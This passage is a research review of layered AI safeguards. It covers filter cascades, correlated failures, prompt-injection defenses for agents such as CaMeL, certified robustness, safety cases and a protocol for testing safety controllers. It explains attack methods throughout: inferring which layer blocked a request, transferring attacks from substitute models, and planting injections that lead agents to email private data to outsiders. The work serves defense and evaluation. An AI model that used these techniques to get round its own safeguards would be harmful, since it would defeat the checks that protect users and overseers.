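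McKenzie and colleagues use "separability" to mean the attacker's ability to deal with each layer individually. In a fully separable system, the attacker can run each filter alone. In a semi-separable one, the attacker has to send requests through the whole system but can tell which layer blocked them. In an inseparable one, the attacker learns only that the system refused.

Suppose that one candidate wording in 100 gets past the input filter and, independently, one in 100 gets past the output filter. An attacker who learns only that the system refused needs about 10,000 attempts, on average, to find a wording that passes both. An attacker who knows which filter blocked each attempt can find something that passes the first in about 100 attempts, keep it, and get past the second in about 100 more. The numbers of attempts needed for each layer are then added instead of multiplied. This assumes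 that getting past the second filter does not undo what worked on the first, which was only partly true of the staged attack, and that attack lost some of its effectiveness.

Systems can inadvertently reveal which layer blocked a request. A filter may return a fixed message while the model's own refusals vary in wording, or a refusal may arrive sooner when it comes from an early layer. At the time of the team's experiments, Claude Opus 4's API disclosed which component had blocked a request, and an attacker could infer this for GPT-5 from the system's behavior over several requests.

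McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, for instance by having the main model write them. They also suggest running each request through every stage, even after one has flagged it, to hide differences in timing. But uniform refusals would leave honest users without the explanations that OpenAI and Anthropic now give, and running every stage would eliminate a cascade's compute savings.

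Hiding which layer responded does not stop attacks developed on a substitute. To counter these attacks, the team advises developers not to release their safeguards, or anything closely related to them, as downloadable models or separate moderation services. It also suggests building safeguards from private data or unreleased models, so that an attacker's substitute will resemble them less. These steps make weaknesses harder for attackers to find but do not remove them, so testers should get more information than attackers would, as OpenAI's outside testers did for GPT-6 Astra.

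### Measuring whether safeguards fail together

Designers often assume that safeguards with different mechanisms have different weaknesses. In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this assumption in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model that is easy to attack. Two safeguards examined the surface of the prompt, two were probes on the model's activations, and one was a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify harmful text. The other two were a system prompt that encouraged refusal and a method that ran several scrambled copies of the prompt and followed the majority.

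The study distinguishes three measures that researchers tend to confuse.

| Measure | How testers obtain it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability to a goal | Attack each safeguard separately and compare which harmful goals succeed | Can an attacker reach the same goals past both? |
| Shared failure on a prompt | Give both safeguards the same prompts | Do both miss the same input? |
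| Success against the stack | Attack the assembled system | How much protection does the deployed system give? |

For the first measure, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately on 100 harmful goals and calculated a correlation, *φ*, for each pair of safeguards. *φ* is 1 if the attacks succeeded on exactly the same goals and 0 if success against one safeguard was unrelated to success against the other. For pairs that did not include the guard model, *φ* ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Without a comparison, those figures would suggest that the safeguards share weaknesses.

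The baseline came from running the same attack three times on the model without safeguards, each time from a different random starting point. The average correlation between the runs' results was 0.620. No safeguard was present, so the results agreed mostly because the attack kept succeeding on the same easy goals. The most strongly correlated pair of safeguards exceeded this baseline by only 0.026, while the three correlations averaged to get the baseline differed by as much as 0.094.

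Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the safeguards clearly did not fail independently, but could not attribute the dependence to any particular pair of mechanisms. Controlling for how easily each goal succeeded against the bare model removed 71% of the average correlation. Eckhardt and Lee described this kind of variation in difficulty. A different kind of attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, also gave no evidence that particular safeguards shared a weakness.

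The second measure is the one that belongs in calculations about a stack. If two layers see the same prompts and miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them, then

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *φ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and the correlation between their misses (*φ*) is 0.62, both miss 6.6% of attacks, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Using the 0.620 from the first measure as *φ* would be wrong, however, because those attacks used different prompts each time.

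Measuring *φ* on shared prompts can mislead when the safeguards block nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of two of the safeguards to block 1% of ordinary instructions. At that setting, neither blocked any of 800 attack prompts, so their correlation was exactly 1. This reflected their inactivity rather than a shared blind spot. Comparing each safeguard with the undefended model on the same prompts reveals the problem.

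### What the assembled stack achieved

Layering helped least by the third measure. The guard model alone cut attack success from 74% to 3%, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six layers together without it. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time against those six, compared with 65% against the strongest of them alone.

Anyone who had tested the six defenses separately would have expected more. All six had failed on 47% of the goals, which suggests that the attack would succeed against the stack 47% of the time. Multiplying the six individual success rates gives 14%, which is even further off, partly because each rate already includes the attack's failures against the undefended model, and multiplying counts those failures six times.

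The team also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member. On Llama-2, a model that refuses more readily, attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time against the six-layer stack and 5.3% against its best layer alone. The difference is too small to show that the extra layers did harm, but it isn't evidence that they helped.

The stack also refused more harmless requests than its parts did separately. Vicuna with no safeguards refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one of them. All seven running together refused 83%, including 23 prompts that none had refused alone. These extra refusals probably occurred because two of the safeguards changed how the model generated its answer.

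The experiments used two small, old models and single requests rather than conversations. The correlations are also informative only when attacks sometimes succeed, because a safeguard that blocks nearly everything leaves almost no failures to compare. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest commercial stacks, but better evidence that adding up results from separate tests can be misleading.

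### Rules and language-model judges

Checks on AI agents provide evidence that different kinds of layers complement each other. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) examined five checks that approve or block an agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database. One was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges, three of them from the same company. The test set contained 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

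| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

*n* = ln(*P*) / ln(*g*),

where *P* is the share of harmful actions that every check misses and *g* is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two judges in the table, ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) is about 1.3. Under a stricter count, in which passing an action to a human reviewer was also a miss, any two judges were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 layers. The rules and one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09. Choosing judges from different companies brought no clear improvement.

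A check's accuracy when tested alone was a poor predictor of what it added to the other checks. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's misses from 13.9% to 11.1% under the stricter count, but they caught nothing that three judges together had missed, because the new rules covered cases that were already easy for the judges.

Yang found no detectable correlation between the failures of rules and judges, but does not claim to have proved that they fail independently. A formal test for independence, planned before the new data collection, was inconclusive. On actions collected by another research team, the pairs of rules and judges fell about midway between independence and complete overlap. Like Alotaibi and Ahmed, Yang could not determine from the data how much of the overlap between judges came from a shared weakness and how much from hard cases.

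Nobody tried to evade the checks in the tests. Yang acknowledges that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules would then add no protection as a second layer, however independent their errors were from the first layer's on the test set. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of harmful actions in a set of cases mostly outside the areas they were written for, so a second layer has to detect harm well in addition to making different errors from the first.

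### When defenses damage each other's inputs

Some defenses rewrite the text that other defenses read, but the formulas so far assume that each layer evaluates the same input separately. In *DEFENSE COMPOSER* (November 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues measured how this rewriting affects agents facing prompt injection. They implemented 13 defenses and ran them alone and in stacks of up to four, for 65 defended arrangements. The main tests used AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

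| Defenses | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of attacks tailored to the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | – |
| Two: boundary markers and a limit on available tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Four: text markers, two text cleaners and an action checker | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8% |
| The same four after repair | 35.0% | 0.0% | – |

No fixed attack succeeded against the four-defense stack, but its agent completed only two of 40 ordinary tasks, and an agent that can do almost nothing is also hard to hijack. Chen and colleagues compared the 38 failures with runs that used fewer defenses. They traced 30 to interactions between defenses and six to a defense that caused the same failure on its own. The cause of the other two was unclear.

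Two reasonable defenses can spoil a task when combined. In one case, the user asked the agent to copy the title "Help me" into a file. One defense inserted markers into the title to show that it came from an outside source. This made the title long enough to trigger a second defense, which deletes text that resembles a command. The second defense removed "Help", and the agent wrote only "me". When the second defense ran first, it ignored the short title and the agent copied it correctly. In another case, the markers changed a file's identification number, so the agent asked for a file that did not exist.

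The repair in the table kept a record of where each piece of cleaned text had come from, so that later defenses and tools could still use it. The repair raised task completion from 5% to 35% without letting any of the fixed attacks succeed, but 35% is still less than half the rate the two-defense stack achieved. Repairs can therefore recover some of the task completion lost in a deep stack without making it the better choice.

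The tailored attacks better test whether four defenses were more secure than two, and they succeeded equally often against both stacks. The comparison is imperfect because each stack faced its own set of 100 attacked runs. When the researchers replayed the attacks without defenses, those written for the two-defense stack succeeded 18% of the time and those written for the four-defense stack 14%, so the two-defense stack may have faced somewhat stronger attacks. At the least, the four-defense stack showed no security advantage that could justify its loss of usefulness.

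### The dispute over adding layers

Supporters of layering point out that no known safeguard is reliable enough to stand alone. Dung and Mai argue that a technique with different failure modes can be more useful than a more reliable one that fails in the same ways as the others. Yang's results give some support to this. The rule set missed more harmful actions than some of the judges, yet adding it to various groups of three judges caught 86 cases those groups had missed, compared with 22 when a fourth judge was added instead.

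McKenzie and colleagues also defend layering, even though they broke their own pipeline, because it stopped all the standard attacks on ClearHarm and made the staged attack less effective. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers. Layers with correlated failures can still help because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed note, a second layer reduces successful attacks whenever it blocks anything that the first one admits.

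This reasoning holds for a layer that can only block and changes nothing else. In practice, new layers often have other effects. They may rewrite text, as in the stacks that Chen and colleagues tested, or reveal to an attacker which part of an attempt failed. They also block some harmless requests, which may force designers to loosen the other layers. A safety controller is even less like a layer that only blocks, because its purpose is to change what the other layers do.

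Critics of deep stacks would rather spend the same effort on one strong check, since another weak check may barely slow an attacker who can already defeat several. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's first set of attacks, the guard model alone protected far better than six other safeguards combined. The second set supports layering equally well. Those attacks succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard, 19% against the guard model, and 7% against the system prompt that encouraged refusal, which had seemed useless in the first set. The second set used far fewer attempts, so a longer search might have defeated the system prompt too. But a defender who had kept only the best safeguard from the first test would have discarded the system prompt, which did best in the second.

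## What can support a claim of robustness

Alotaibi and Ahmed's ranking of safeguards reversed when the attacks changed, so neither set of results could support a general claim about robustness. A proof, a measurement of the resources an attack requires, and the failure of serious attempts to break the defense can each support a different kind of claim.

| Ground | What a developer can claim |
|---|---|
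| Proof | Under stated assumptions, no input of a stated kind can cause a stated harm |
| Measured cost | A stated kind of attacker needed about this much time, money or access on the date of the test |
| Failed attempts | These attackers, with this access and effort, found no way through |

Systems with the same test result can have very different support for a claim of robustness. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 prompt-injection tests on agents built with GPT-5.5. No attack succeeded against the agents with a defense whose design came with a proof or against the agents with no defense. The result for the undefended agents shows only that the benchmark's attacks did not work on that model, and the paper warns against treating it as general robustness.

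### Certificates

Certified smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of a picture, is a simple case of a proof. It is also called randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the majority answer stays the same if the attacker's change to the picture is smaller than

*R* = (*σ*/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)].

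Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ is the probability that a noisy copy falls in the winning category, and *p*₂ is the same for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With two categories and *σ* = 0.5, *R* is 0.64 if 90% of noisy copies fall in the winning category and 1.16 if 99% do. *R* is a distance, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the changes to all color values, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker could reach a distance of 1 by changing one value from minimum to maximum, or a thousand values by about 8 steps out of 255 each.

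The proof works for any classifier, however large. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' system classified 49% of pictures correctly with a certified distance of at least 0.5, but only 12% with a certified distance of at least 3. A certificate does not guarantee that the original answer was right.

A certificate for text needs a different measure of distance. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) defines its radius as the largest number of token edits that cannot change a classifier's decision. The certificate helps if an attacker starts from a prompt that the classifier correctly labels harmful and changes a few words. If an attacker instead writes a new prompt that the classifier wrongly labels safe, the certificate only guarantees the same mistake for similar prompts.

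Some certificates also depend on an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its original proof assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least *k* characters of the attacker's added text have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this assumption on two small models and found that the attack success rate fell gradually as more characters changed. On one fitted curve, attacks still worked about 10% of the time after ten changes, and the curve leveled off at about 4%.

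Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the assumption with a weaker one, that such attacks succeed with probability at most *ε*, and estimate *ε* from two existing attack methods. The proof holds for attacks that random changes disrupt as easily as the measured ones. An attacker who searched for wording that survives random changes could raise *ε*, so the certificate partly rests on a static test.

### Guarantees by design

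A system can also limit what hostile text can cause, even if the text manipulates a model. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, does this for agents. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take. A second, quarantined model processes emails, web pages and other outside material, but cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the program and passes data between the steps without showing it to the privileged model.

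Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague, but someone has hidden an instruction in the notes to send them to an outsider. The quarantined model may follow the hidden instruction and produce a bad summary, but the program has no step that emails the outsider. CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy can use these records to block the call, for example if it would send private data to someone not allowed to read it.

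The main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which means that the agent takes only actions in a plan made from trusted input. It does not depend on the model resisting the injection, but it has several limits:

- **Choices within the plan.** If the program branches on what a web page shows, an attacker who controls the page can choose the branch. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows that fake buttons can lead an agent down a dangerous path already in its plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) therefore defines a separate property, data-flow integrity, which requires the outcome to stay within what the user authorized.
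- **The user.** CaMeL trusts the user's prompt. It is not a defense against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.
- **The answer.** Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that CaMeL does not inspect the text it returns, so a summary could pass a malicious instruction on to a human reader. They work for a security company and propose additions to CaMeL, but this limit follows from the design.
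- **The software.** Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL has no formal verification, which its designers acknowledged. A bug in the interpreter could break the guarantee.

*From Models to Services* (2026) explains that the design also cannot handle tasks whose steps must depend on untrusted material. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

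In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) distinguishes the system's proven properties from those that were only measured. The system ranks inputs from most to least trusted: the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, and web pages. Ordinary code, not a model, decides which operation to run and whether to allow any outside action, based on the channel each input arrived through and not its wording. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 input configurations, found none in which a less trusted source changed the operation or authorized an action, and proved that the result extends to longer chains of inputs.

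No such proof covers the wording of the answer. To protect the wording, the model first rewrites less trusted material as plain facts without commands, then answers from labeled blocks. This raised the share of injections resisted from 27% to 94% on new test material. Attackers who adapted to the defense lowered it to 87%, with a wide confidence interval of 70% to 95% because each kind of attack was tested in only 30 scenarios. In one failure, the system wrote a haiku, as the injected text demanded, instead of summarizing the relationship between two characters, but it took no unauthorized action.

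Shkolnikov's proof assumes that nobody has compromised the operator, the code that labels the channels, the monitor or the software that carries out actions. It also covers only the system's own actions, so it would not protect a person or a second program that acted on the haiku. This limits its use for most of the safety controllers discussed so far, because in a jailbreak the text or image is itself the harm.

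### A guarantee stops at an unproved gate

Suppose a developer has a layer that provably stops every attack that reaches it, and saves money by running it only when a learned gate flags a request. For an input that keeps the gate shut, the layer does not run and the proof does not apply. Therefore

P(attack succeeds) = P(gate stays shut and the remaining safeguards fail) ≤ P(gate stays shut).

If the gate misses 10% of an attacker's prompts, the proof allows up to 10% of them to succeed. An attacker who finds one wording that the gate reliably misses can reuse it, and the proof then allows up to 100% of those prompts to succeed. The claim about the whole system is therefore no stronger than the evidence about the gate.

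A developer can restore the guarantee by running the layer on every request or by proving that the gate runs it whenever it should. The proof is easier if the gate's decision depends on nothing the attacker controls. Shkolnikov's monitor meets this condition as long as the channel labels are correct. A gate that must detect harmful wording cannot meet it, because the attacker chooses the wording.

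Proving every component separately may still not be enough. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, studied cascades of image classifiers that can each certify their own answers. The cascade tries them in order, returns the first answer that has a certificate, and presents that certificate as its own. This example follows their proof that the cascade's certificate can be false:

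| Picture | First classifier | Second classifier | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cat, no certificate | Dog, with certificate | Dog, with certificate |
| Slightly changed | Cat, with certificate | Dog, no certificate | Cat, with certificate |

Neither classifier changed its answer, so both certificates were true, but the small change to the picture altered which classifier the cascade used. Mangal and colleagues built an attack that exploits this weakness. In the worst case, a cascade with correct and supposedly certified answers on 97% of test pictures had an accuracy of 11% under attack. The cascades were almost always less robust than their best single member. A weighted vote among all the classifiers can keep the guarantee.

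Schedulers that vary the noise strength with the input have a similar problem, because the formula for *R* assumes the same strength for every picture. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) showed that the usual certificate is then unjustified, because an attacker's change to the picture can also change the noise. For CIFAR-10 pictures whose winning category has a probability of 99.9%, no certificate of this kind is possible if a nearby picture receives less than 95.3% of the original's noise. For ImageNet, the threshold is 99.4%. The paper provides valid certificates for noise that varies very slowly, but a controller that sharply reduces protection on inputs it classifies as harmless could not use them.

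Agents that call other agents can lose a guarantee in the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents CaMeL, then had the first agent send database text to the third as part of an instruction. The third agent treated its caller as a trusted user, so an instruction hidden in the database changed its plan and led it to email private data to an outsider. Across five models, standard benchmark attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent had it. The team's repair, which sends instructions and outside data through separate channels, lowered the 0.2% rate to zero but reduced task success by another 3.2 percentage points on the benchmark of professional tasks.

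### The dispute over attack cost

For most harmful text and images, developers cannot prove that a system is robust, nor can they plausibly claim that no attack exists. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* notes that, according to the UK AI Security Institute's first trends report, safeguards had improved but every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. Developers can still claim that an attack takes more resources than most attackers will spend.

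Nasr and colleagues reject this standard for any defense that can be broken with a day of ordinary computing. They accept a defense that relies on being hard to break if, as with encryption, breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has. Developers answer that their attackers lack a cryptanalyst's expertise and unlimited patience. An attacker needs skill, time and many queries, and may have several accounts banned in the process.

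Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turn the developers' position into a calculation. They consider a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The expected damage per year is

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a success. *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards make each stage take longer, so fewer people last until they succeed. The added risk from the assistant, called its uplift, is the expected damage with the assistant minus the expected damage without it.

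As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 100 people a year attempt a project and everyone who persists long enough succeeds.

| Situation | Days needed | People who persist |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 120 | 7 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 30 |
| Safeguards add 40 days | 100 | 10 |
| A shared jailbreak cuts the added time to 2 days | 62 | 29 |

The safeguards reduce the uplift from 23 successes to 3, although anyone with enough patience can defeat them. A claim about how much effort an attack takes can therefore be meaningful even when the defense is breakable. The calculation requires the first row, which shows what motivated people could do with ordinary tools such as web search, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds that red-team reports rarely measure this.

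The last row shows why the effort needed to find an attack can be misleading. An expert may need weeks to find a universal jailbreak that a novice could then copy in minutes. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release, search the internet for new jailbreaks, and buy them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. If risk is heading above the agreed limit, the developer must reduce it within a month, restricting access if necessary. In their simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, but that figure depends on illustrative settings.

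Automation also makes attacks cheaper to find. A safety claim based on the hours that human testers spent weakens once software can do the same search. McKenzie and colleagues' transferred attack needed only about $30 of computing. Account bans may remain an obstacle for longer, because an automated search sends many suspicious queries and can trigger a ban, as the UK AI Security Institute found with its own attack. But an attacker who develops the attack on a substitute system avoids most of those queries.

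Nasr and colleagues are right that none of this makes a defense secure in the usual sense. A developer can still justify releasing a model by arguing that misuse would take too much effort, if the argument specifies the attacker and the harm, counts the effort of using an attack that is already known, and rests on recent tests. The argument works best for harms that take weeks and many requests. Clymer and colleagues say it is hard to make when a few requests are enough, and they leave open how to handle harms that happen too fast for a developer to respond. They also limit their case to novices, which excludes well-funded groups.

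### What failed attacks are worth

Nasr and colleagues argue that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How much such a failure should reassure a developer depends on how likely the testers were to find a weakness if one existed. Let *d* be that probability. If a sound defense always passes, Bayes' rule gives

odds of a weakness after the test = odds before × (1 − *d*).

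Suppose a developer initially estimates an 80% chance that a serious weakness exists, or odds of 4 to 1, because published defenses have so often been broken.

| Chance that the testers would find it | Chance of a weakness after they find none |
|---|---|
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 99% | 4% |

A weak test adds little support to a claim of robustness, however many prompts it contains. The testers' skill, access and effort all raise *d*. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, a stronger attacker succeeded where three weaker ones had found nothing. Experts outside Anthropic's bounty program found universal jailbreaks for a cascade that had held up fairly well in the program.

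Small samples add a separate uncertainty. One of Shkolnikov's adaptive attacks failed in all 30 scenarios, but an attack that succeeds nearly 10% of the time would still fail in all 30 about once in 20 such tests. Shkolnikov also designed the defense and the attacks, and writes that a defense its own authors could not break is "only a floor".

Clymer and colleagues set conditions meant to keep *d* high. The testers should be more skilled on average than the attackers in the threat model and have at least the same information and resources. They should earn large sums for success and have no stake in the company. The developer should not train the safeguards on the testers' queries, except through the patching that will also run after release, because the safeguards could otherwise become good at stopping only these testers. Nasr and colleagues add that designers should make it easy for others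 to test their defenses with attacks.

Bans need a separate test. Testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, so Clymer and colleagues let them continue but add a time penalty whenever the system would have banned them. A second team works out how long it takes to get around the identity checks, which determines the penalty.

### Safety cases for misuse safeguards

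A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. The five principles in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (February 2025) form a step-by-step plan for evaluating safeguards. In Clymer and colleagues' application of the plan, the developer specifies the attacker and the harm, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence about them, plans how to respond to new evidence, and finally sets out the whole argument. As of late October 2026, the institute's list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, included no newer edition of the principles or the example safety case.

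In the example, the main claim is that the assistant does not raise one class of risk above a set limit. Supporting claims cover the choice of test requests, the skill of the testers, the effect of bans, the estimate of uplift and the speed of the developer's response. If any of these fails, the main claim may fail too. Many rest on expert judgment, and Clymer and colleagues call their uplift calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Cautious assumptions can compensate for some of the uncertainty, but excessive caution would produce false warnings and burden developers needlessly.

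One of the supporting claims is that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those users will face. This is especially hard to show for a system with a safety controller. In the example, every request passes through an input classifier and every answer through an output classifier, so the test system and the released one can run the same checks. A controller may vary the checks by request, account or time, so the developer also needs evidence that an attacker cannot steer the released system into a weaker setting than any the testers faced.

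## A test protocol for defenses with controllers

To find out whether an attacker can push a controller into its weaker settings, testers have to examine the controller separately as well as attack the whole system. Published guidance covers part of this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a checklist of mistakes that had ruined earlier tests of image classifiers. Croce and colleagues extended the checklist to defenses that adjust themselves during inference, and Nasr and colleagues drew lessons for language models. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to check whether an attack is strong enough to be informative. None of this work is about safety controllers, so several steps in the table are inferences from how controllers work.

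| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| State the claim, threat model, thresholds and benign refusal rate | Carlini and colleagues |
| Freeze the defense and tell the attackers how it works | Carlini and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues |
| Check that the attacks can find a weakness planted on purpose | Zimmermann and colleagues |
| Remove the controller and attack what remains | Croce and colleagues |
| Force the controller's output to its least protective value | Inferred |
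| Replace the risk estimator with a perfect one | Inferred |
| Measure the estimator's error under attack | Inferred |
| Run a joint attack on the whole system | Published for detectors, inferred for controllers |
| Provoke false alarms and extra computation | Inferred |
| Have people confirm that the harm is real | Nasr and colleagues |
| Retest after changes | Inferred |

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically, because a useless defense could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defenses do not. The same caution applies to this longer list.

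### Fixing the claim and the defense

A developer who says only that a system is "robust" has not said what would count as a failure. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a claim is either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. For an image generator with a controller, a testable claim might be that an attacker with an ordinary account, full knowledge of the design and 500 attempts per goal can obtain a prohibited image for at most 20% of 1,000 listed goals. The claim would also state that the system refuses at most 0.5% of ordinary prompts.

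The refusal rate belongs in the claim because a developer could otherwise block more attacks by lowering a threshold and refusing more harmless requests. For defenses that reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how the error rates change with the threshold. Removing a controller usually lowers the refusal rate too, so part of the controller's apparent benefit may come from refusing more requests. A fair comparison therefore also includes the underlying safeguard by itself, with its threshold tightened until it refuses as many harmless requests as the full system.

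The developer then freezes everything that affects the controller's decisions, including model weights, thresholds, hidden prompts, schedules and account rules. The attackers start work only after that, with a full description of the system. Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to keep some information secret, like an encryption key, but only if the defender can easily replace the secret and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A controller's threshold often fails the second condition, because an attacker can estimate it by trial and error if users can tell when an extra check has run.

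Testers can measure how much a secret contributes to a defense by running the same attack with and without knowledge of it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *SecInfer* for a defense against prompt injection. Their system generates five answers to each request, choosing a hidden system prompt at random for each one. For open-ended tasks, a judge model then selects the answer that best fits the user's task. Across six kinds of task, the attack succeeded at most 3% of the time on any one kind when optimized without knowledge of the hidden prompts, and at most 6% with that knowledge.

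### Checking the attack

An attack may fail against a defense because the attack is weak. The test by Zimmermann and colleagues checks for this by planting a known weakness. For each picture, the tester generates many slightly altered copies, some well within the permitted change and some at its limit. The tester keeps the defended network but replaces its last layer with a new one, trained to put the two groups of copies in different categories. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every copy at the limit is an adversarial example, because a permitted change has altered the network's answer. The tester then runs the original attack on this modified network. If the attack finds no adversarial examples, it is too weak to test the real defense.

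Random guessing is the baseline, and if it also finds the planted examples, the test is too easy. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, and the original attacks failed it for eleven. Later attacks had already broken nine of those, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger attacks also broke the other two.

For defenses with a detector, the test has a second, inverted version that is especially relevant to controllers. In the ordinary version, the attack has to find a planted example that the detector misses. If the detector rarely flags anything in this setting, an attack that ignores it can still pass. The inverted version therefore requires the attack to find a planted example that the detector flags. Only an attack that takes the detector into account is likely to pass both versions.

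A tester could adapt this to a safety controller by changing a copy of it so that one unusual but harmless writing style always receives a low risk score. A good joint attack should find that style, and random rewording should rarely do so. In the inverted version, the attack would have to produce the harmful result while keeping the score high. Planting a realistic weakness is harder in text than in images because there is no fixed limit on which inputs the search must cover. Passing would therefore show only that the attack can find one kind of weakness, though this is still more than most published tests show.

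A simpler check is to run the attack on the undefended model. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended system is not evidence that the defense works.

### Separating the controller from the rest

**Removing the controller** shows what the underlying safeguard achieves alone. The attackers have to design new attacks for this version too, since attacks that predate the safeguard may understate its weaknesses. Croce and colleagues made this comparison for the nine image defenses they evaluated and found that several added nothing to the underlying classifier.

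Removing a component can still mislead testers if they don't record which component stopped each attack. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) built four artificial chat services and attacked them with an automated scanner. The scanner found 40 vulnerabilities in the service with no defenses and 25 in one with only a filter for known jailbreak phrases. It found six in a service that only limited answer length, choice of model and request rate, and none in a service with all these defenses and two more.

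The limits appeared to be the best single defense because the scanner sent requests so quickly that the rate limit cut many of them off. This eliminated the jailbreak findings, although nothing in that service could recognize a jailbreak. In a separate test with 60 attack prompts, the service with only the limits blocked nearly all of them at full speed but none once Maiorano slowed the requests down, so an attacker could have avoided the limits by waiting between attempts. The services returned canned text, so the figures are weak evidence about real products, but someone testing one could easily make the same mistake.

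Maiorano also placed a real language model behind the phrase filter, and the combination blocked exactly as many prompts as the filter alone. The study did not test the model without the filter, so it could not determine what the model's own safety training contributed. Maiorano also notes that testing defenses one at a time cannot reveal how they interact. Testing every combination of *k* components takes 2ᵏ configurations, or 16 for four components, so testers with limited budgets have to choose the interactions that matter most. For a controller, the most important interaction is its effect on the safeguard it directs.

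**Forcing the least protective output** shows what would happen if an attacker completely fooled the controller. The tester bypasses the estimator and supplies the most lenient decision that the controller can make. In a cascade, the second check never runs. In a scheduler, protection starts as late and ends as early as the rules permit. The tester leaves signals that the attacker cannot influence unchanged. Carlini and colleagues set a partial precedent by advising that, if a setting is supposed to make attacks harder, the designers should show that the system is vulnerable when the setting is wrong.

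If the forced decision is the most lenient one for every input, no attack on the estimator can do better than the best attack on this version of the system. But the most lenient decision may depend on the request. For example, a router's weaker model may refuse less often but know less about the harmful subject. The tester should then force each route in turn and count a goal as achieved if any route yields the harmful result. For image controllers that decide again at every step, testing every sequence of decisions is impractical, so the tester has to test a few extreme sequences instead.

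**Supplying a perfect estimator** tests the opposite case. The testers chose the goals, so they know which requests are harmful and can pass the correct risk level to the rest of the controller. Any attack that still succeeds does so because the intervention is too weak or comes at the wrong time. If many succeed, improving the estimator will not solve the problem.

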